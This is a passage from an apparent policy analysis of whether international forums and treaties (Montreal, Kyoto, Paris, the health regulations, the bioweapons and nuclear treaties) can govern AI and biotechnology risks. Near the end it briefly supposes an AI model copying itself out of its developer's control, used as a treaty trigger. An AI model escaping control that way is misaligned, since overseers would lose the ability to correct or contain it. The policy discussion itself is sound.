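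British policy on AI shows how a forum could displace a law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament to do more at home. If the Manchester Compact takes two years and then fails, Britain will have lost two years in which it could have legislated. But Burnham's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before the 2024 election and kept postponing them long before anyone proposed the compact, so the compact is probably more an excuse for the delay than its cause.

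The Carolina Principles raise a different worry, that a forum can make binding rules harder to pass. Stan argues that national governments cite such texts when they act at home. If a ministry wants a new AI regulator, opponents may now object that it agreed in Chapel Hill to rely on existing ones. The EU still began preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after accepting the principles, but a smaller country that depends on American trade might be more easily discouraged.

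Forums seem to help most when they do the technical work before governments are ready to act on it. Leaders could agree on Basel III within two years partly because the Basel Committee had been comparing countries' methods for more than three decades. A similar network of government AI testing institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. If those institutes agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, frightened governments will have a method ready to adopt. Otherwise, governments may write rules in a panic or be unable to compare one another's results.

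Even then, somebody would have to impose consequences for ignoring the standards. The United States and Britain agreed on their own bank rules in 1987 and used access to their markets to press other countries to join them. Britain could try something similar by passing an AI law that covers foreign developers who want British customers, then inviting other governments to match it. Britain has a much smaller share of the AI market than it had of international banking, so the threat of losing access to its customers would be less effective without the EU. This approach would still probably give the Manchester Compact a better chance than waiting for everyone to agree first.

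## Whether global treaties bind when large states object

The evidence that treaties are more reliable than summit promises is weak, even though treaties are legally binding. In 2022 the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first review of all attempts to measure what treaties achieve, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

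### What 224 studies found

Hoffman and colleagues found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and statistically analysed the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman, two of the team, summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The main postwar trade agreement was associated with less child labour, while the UN's convention on children's rights was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face little penalty for breaking them.

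The team also compared transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement as ways of holding members to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, enforcement clauses appeared in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones, and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore compares two treaties that had such clauses with 31 that did not. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked with or without them. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, even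 if the treaty has no enforcement clause.

The method may also make trade treaties look more effective than they are compared with other treaties. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5%, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 15%, would score only 1.3. The score depends on how precisely researchers can estimate an effect as well as on its size, and they have far more data on trade than on torture or secret weapons. A treaty meant to prevent something rare, such as nuclear war, is especially hard to evaluate this way.

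Two other findings are harder to interpret. Effects looked larger when researchers measured them from signing than from later legal steps. Perhaps negotiating a treaty changes governments' minds, but governments may also sign when they are about to change their policies anyway. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups did better, but this may be because large groups tend to take on harder subjects.

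An average across such different treaties cannot show whether a particular design would work for AI or biotechnology. Individual cases are more informative, especially those where a large state refused to cooperate.

| Treaty | What members owe | Who checks | What a breach costs | What large states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ending the use of listed chemicals by fixed dates | Members report, and scientists measure the air | Possible loss of funding and of trade in the chemicals | All joined |
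| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Limits on rich countries' emissions | Expert reviewers | A tighter limit in the next period | The United States never joined, and Canada left |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | A new target every five years and regular reports | Expert reviewers | Criticism | The United States left twice |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Prompt reports of dangerous outbreaks | The WHO, which needs consent to visit | Criticism | China reported late in 2020, and the United States rejected the 2024 amendments |
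| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | Nobody | A complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union cheated, and the United States rejected a plan for inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | No nuclear weapons, for all but five members | IAEA inspectors | Referral to the Security Council and possible sanctions | The five kept their weapons, and India never joined |

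### How the Montreal Protocol kept everyone in

Most refrigerators and many spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs over about 12 years. Every country has since joined the agreement, and members have ended nearly all use of almost 100 chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

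The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and later stopped exporting CFCs to them. Members also banned imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992.

Members also agreed in 1990 to create a fund that pays poorer countries' extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment that will save it $1 million, the fund pays the remaining $2 million. China and India, which had held back until then, joined in 1991 and 1992. Similar assistance seems to attract members to environmental treaties in general, while monitoring and enforcement clauses don't seem to deter them.

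The third important feature is a limited supranational authority. If members cannot agree, a two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadline for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The majority must include most of the richer members voting and most of the poorer ones. The new deadline binds every member, including those that voted against it. Members have adjusted the deadlines six times, always by consensus, but a country that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

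Large states have broken the Montreal Protocol's rules. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted Russia's CFC exports, governments helped pay to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to be making almost none. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, so discovering the problem did not require access to Chinese factories. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

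### Why ozone was an easier problem

The United States had good reason to act even if no other country did. An American government estimate from the late 1980s put the country's long-run cost of carrying out the Montreal Protocol at about $21 billion. The expected benefits, mostly avoided deaths from skin cancer, were about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if none did. In Barrett's model, a state that keeps so much of the benefit of its own action will act without a treaty, so the treaty's main function was to bring in other countries.

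The companies that made CFCs could also make the replacements. DuPont, the American firm that produced about a quarter of the world's supply, began supporting international controls in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. A worldwide ban would create a market for its new products and stop foreign competitors from selling the old ones.

*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, on which governments want the same thing, and "malign" ones, on which their interests conflict. Some of the researchers it covers regard ozone depletion as a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. But in 1987 Britain and France had resisted deep cuts, so the problem became more benign as the science improved and substitutes appeared.

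The treaty has also done much to limit global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* describes a 2007 study that conservatively estimated that, without the treaty, CFCs would have added nearly half as much to global warming by 2010 as carbon dioxide.

In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. The United States ratified it in 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republican senators, although their party had opposed most climate treaties. American companies made the next generation of substitutes, and members will stop trading hydrofluorocarbons with non-members in 2033. It is hard to say how much the companies and the trade rule each contributed to ratification, but a trade rule would have been much harder to pass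 without companies that stood to gain from it.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries binding emission limits for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below their 1990 levels. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against accepting any such treaty that exempted developing countries, and President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions rose. In 2011 it gave notice that it was withdrawing, so it did not have to buy emission credits from other countries to cover the difference.

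Every country that remained bound by its Kyoto limit to the end complied, some by buying credits. Russia and Ukraine met theirs without effort because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Worldwide emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that a Kyoto target lowered a country's own emissions by about 7%, but not the emissions caused by what it consumed, because imports replaced some domestic production. The 7% estimate is uncertain because most of the countries that accepted targets were already inclined to cut emissions.

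The Paris Agreement requires less, and almost every country has stayed in it. Each country chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years and must report on its progress, but it has no clear legal duty to reach the target. A committee can discuss failures with the country concerned but can't punish it. Only 13 of 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for new targets, and the others faced no penalty.

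The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention under which the agreement was adopted. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. No other country left the Paris Agreement in the year after Trump gave notice, partly because the agreement requires little of its members.

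The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) describes the Paris Agreement as the anchor of global climate governance and current action as insufficient. In 2024 the world was 1.55°C warmer than before industrialisation, although a single year does not break the agreement's 1.5°C goal. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions were about 75% higher than in 1990. Their growth has slowed since 2015, but cheap solar panels and batteries, many of them Chinese, probably explain more of the slowdown than any duty under the agreement. Chinese manufacturers would have had good reason to make them even if the Paris talks had failed, though national targets helped create demand.

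### A court that can advise but not compel

Vanuatu and its allies tried to get a stronger legal duty from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In July 2025 the court unanimously advised that states must use their best efforts to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that their national targets must reflect the highest ambition they can manage. A state that breaks these duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation, if someone can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage.

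In the court's view, much of this duty comes from customary law, which also binds states outside the climate treaties, including any that leave the Paris Agreement. But the opinion is not binding, and the court can order a state to pay only if that state has accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force, so Vanuatu could not sue either country there without that country's consent.

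National courts are the more promising route. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court, relying partly on European human rights law, ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Judges elsewhere can now cite the international court's opinion in similar cases. As in the EU, such litigation works best against governments that obey their own courts.

### Outbreak reports and COVID-19

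The International Health Regulations require a government to tell the WHO about a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of SARS. The WHO can also use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, but it cannot send investigators without that government's permission.

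In late December 2019 the WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources, not from a formal notification from China. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the first sequence did not become public until 11 January, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency ten days later. Its investigators did not begin work in Wuhan until January 2021, and in 2025 its scientific advisers said that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences they had requested.

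*What if states don't listen?*, an essay on catastrophic risk, quotes the judgment that the international system for reporting outbreaks "failed at what it had been specifically redesigned in 2005 to do". The essay argues that technical help and better incentives cannot sway a government that refuses to cooperate, so some plans for preventing catastrophe require limits on sovereignty. That is a fair criticism of the regulations on reporting, but China's delay was not the only failure. Many governments did little for weeks after the WHO raised the alarm, and more authority to investigate in Wuhan would not have made them act.

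The regulations also failed to protect a country that obeyed them. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Within days, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa against the WHO's advice. The regulations limit such measures, but nobody could punish the governments that imposed them.

In 2024 governments amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency, and to improve funding. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not opted out. The United States had rejected them two months earlier.

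### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

Governments meant a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, to fix the larger problems. WHO's assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country. Countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

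The agreement expressly denies the WHO's staff any power to change national laws or order vaccination, travel bans or lockdowns. Critics in several countries had claimed that it would grant these powers. The clause made the agreement easier to accept, and it leaves every decision about an emergency with the state concerned. Negotiators never discussed creating an agency with the powers that Blake and Gilman propose.

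The annex is supposed to set out an exchange in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers reserve 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic for the WHO to distribute, at least half of that as donations. The main dispute is how firmly to bind the companies. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that most regional groups at the September talks wanted standard, legally binding contracts. The EU opposed these, and its chief negotiator had criticised the "transactional approach".

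African countries would go further with a "federated" model, in which samples and data would stay with countries or regional centres and a company would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. Algeria objected to "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The EU prefers a "hybrid" model.

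Poorer countries have limited leverage here because if one country publishes a virus's sequence, every manufacturer can use it. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a sample of the virus, within days of the Chinese sequence appearing online. Pakistan replied at the November talks that finding a sequence is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access. This is true for research that needs live samples, and companies may also value legal certainty, but a published sequence may be enough for the first vaccine against a new virus.

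Progress has been slow even on definitions. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September governments were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though delegates saw their positions converging. The annex was originally due in May 2026, but after two more weeks of talks in November, governments were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

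The United States is not taking part. It left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice, owing more than $200 million in dues. It had been the largest donor, providing about 15% of the WHO's funding, and the WHO cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. The US government has meanwhile sought health agreements with individual African governments that combine aid with access to samples. These could undermine the annex, because a government that already has an American deal needs a global one less. American manufacturers could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government would not require them to.

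### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons, and almost every country belongs to it, but it has no system for checking whether members comply. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the leak until 1992.

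A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its allies may have a veto. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was baseless, but the convention had no trusted inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and confirmed this.

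Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and defence programmes, and the talks collapsed. The first objection had some merit. A fermenter can make vaccines one month and anthrax the next, and a weapons programme can fit in a building that looks like any other laboratory. Inspections could still have made cheating harder, because a large programme like the Soviet one needs many sites and depends on thousands of people keeping quiet.

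American policy has changed somewhat since then. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could perhaps compare trade records, publications and satellite images to identify suspicious sites, but someone would still have to visit them.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been discussing how to strengthen it since 2022 and met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a message to the meeting, António Guterres pointed out that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow scientific developments (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A scientific body would be easier to agree on than verification because it would not need to accuse anyone. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening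 the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must also cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on agriculture and military equipment.

The Security Council can impose rules without waiting for states to ratify them. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* counts it among the four main binding instruments on biosecurity, with the convention, the health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement. None of the four mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally read such rules as covering new technologies. All five permanent members accepted Resolution 1540, which does not limit their own arsenals. A committee collects governments' reports on how they have carried it out,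 but cannot punish those that do little.

### What states accepted from nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspections are the most intrusive oversight that most states have accepted from any global body. IAEA inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They try to detect the loss of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, which they treat as roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month.

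At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it next to buildings they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and look for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but each had to consent, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

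The inspectors caught North Korea early, in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It refused further access and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then froze its programme in 1994 in exchange for fuel and the promise of new reactors. After that deal broke down, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

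The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served most of the period in 1993. Other members could not agree on whether its withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test, and China, which feared a collapse on its border, enforced them unevenly. In 2024 Russia, by then receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Inspectors had given governments warning, but the governments did not agree on how to respond.

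Some governments will also accept almost any penalty to get nuclear weapons. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led Pakistan, said in 1965 that his country would get a bomb if India did, adding that "we will eat grass or leaves, even go hungry". Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its weapons in 1998.

States can also respond with force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined nine days later, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The attacks damaged the nuclear programme but left the IAEA unable to account for much of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Other governments may also have concluded from the attacks that accepting inspectors does not protect them.

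Even so, nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

### What the treaties themselves achieved

The Montreal Protocol achieved worldwide membership mostly because of its rules. The trade ban and the fund gave South Korea, China and India reasons to join that had little to do with preventing skin cancer. The deep CFC cuts in the largest Western economies owe more to cheap substitutes and obvious self-interest than to the rules. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

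The great powers acted outside the treaty to prevent much of the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, which could have built bombs, and put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea to abandon secret programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union controlled its allies in Eastern Europe. The treaty's inspections provided evidence that other governments would believe, which neither superpower could do. Sweden could give up its weapons research more easily when it could see that its neighbours were not starting their own.

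Rhodes and Kemp observe that treaties on catastrophic risks often lack clear means of enforcement. Governments usually left these out on purpose, so the rules of the other treaties are not necessarily worse written. American negotiators wanted the Paris Agreement to have no binding targets, partly because the Senate would have rejected them. If someone had added a trade ban in 2015, the United States, China and India would probably have stayed out. Stronger clauses help when the leading states already want the result and need a way to bring in the rest, but they can do little to make the leading states want it.

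A treaty without a large state can still be useful. Kyoto produced Europe's carbon market, which the EU kept and strengthened after the protocol lost importance. Members of the WHO still exchange data about outbreaks. But a large state's absence matters more for some risks than for others. Without the United States, the Paris Agreement still covers nearly 90% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, whereas an AI treaty would miss most of the leading developers.

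### Conditions for biotechnology and AI

Few of the conditions that helped in the past hold fully for either technology.

| What helped in the past | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Partly. Laboratories are numerous, but fewer companies make DNA to order | Yes for advanced chips and leading models, but not for copies of open-weight models |
| A cheap substitute | Often. Screening orders costs little, and many risky experiments have safer alternatives | No. Nothing safer does the same work as the most capable models |
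| Outsiders can detect a breach | Rarely, until something escapes | Partly. Big data centres are visible, but their use is not |
| Members control something outsiders need | Partly. They can withhold funding and equipment | Yes, but the main supplier is the United States |
| Great powers want the rule for themselves | Probably for terrorism and accidents, but less so for their own defence research | Not clearly, while each hopes to win the race |

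DNA screening comes closest to the ozone case. It would cost suppliers little, and no government gains much from letting unvetted customers order pieces of a pandemic virus. Treaty members could refuse to buy from suppliers in countries without screening, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes international agreement as the most effective approach but a new global consensus as unlikely. A trade rule among the main buyers would not need every country's consent. The Security Council could also extend the approach of Resolution 1540 to DNA suppliers if its permanent members agreed.

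State weapons programmes are a much harder problem. A government that wants such a weapon won't give it up for a cheap substitute, and other countries can't detect its work by sampling the air, as they did with China's CFCs. Inspections of declared high-risk laboratories would help to clear innocent countries of suspicion, but would probably miss a small secret programme.

A treaty that exempted the leading states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, would be a poor model for AI because the most dangerous systems are likely to appear first in those states. If the United States and China both came to fear losing control of their systems, each would have selfish reasons to want limits on the other.

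Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which members' obligations would increase rapidly when early warning signs of a catastrophe appear. The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent, since its members first agreed on modest cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and tightened them as the evidence grew. For AI, countries could agree now that a specified event, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control, would trigger shared inspections or a temporary halt to larger training runs. Governments might accept this more easily than an immediate limit, because each can hope the event will never happen.

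An AI treaty would need better exit rules than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. North Korea acquired nuclear material and knowledge as a member, left when it was ready to use them, and kept both. An AI treaty could require a year's notice, keep inspectors in place during that year, and commit the other members in advance to stop supplying chips to any country that leaves. That would deter most countries, but the United States could still leave, and its companies would keep their chips.
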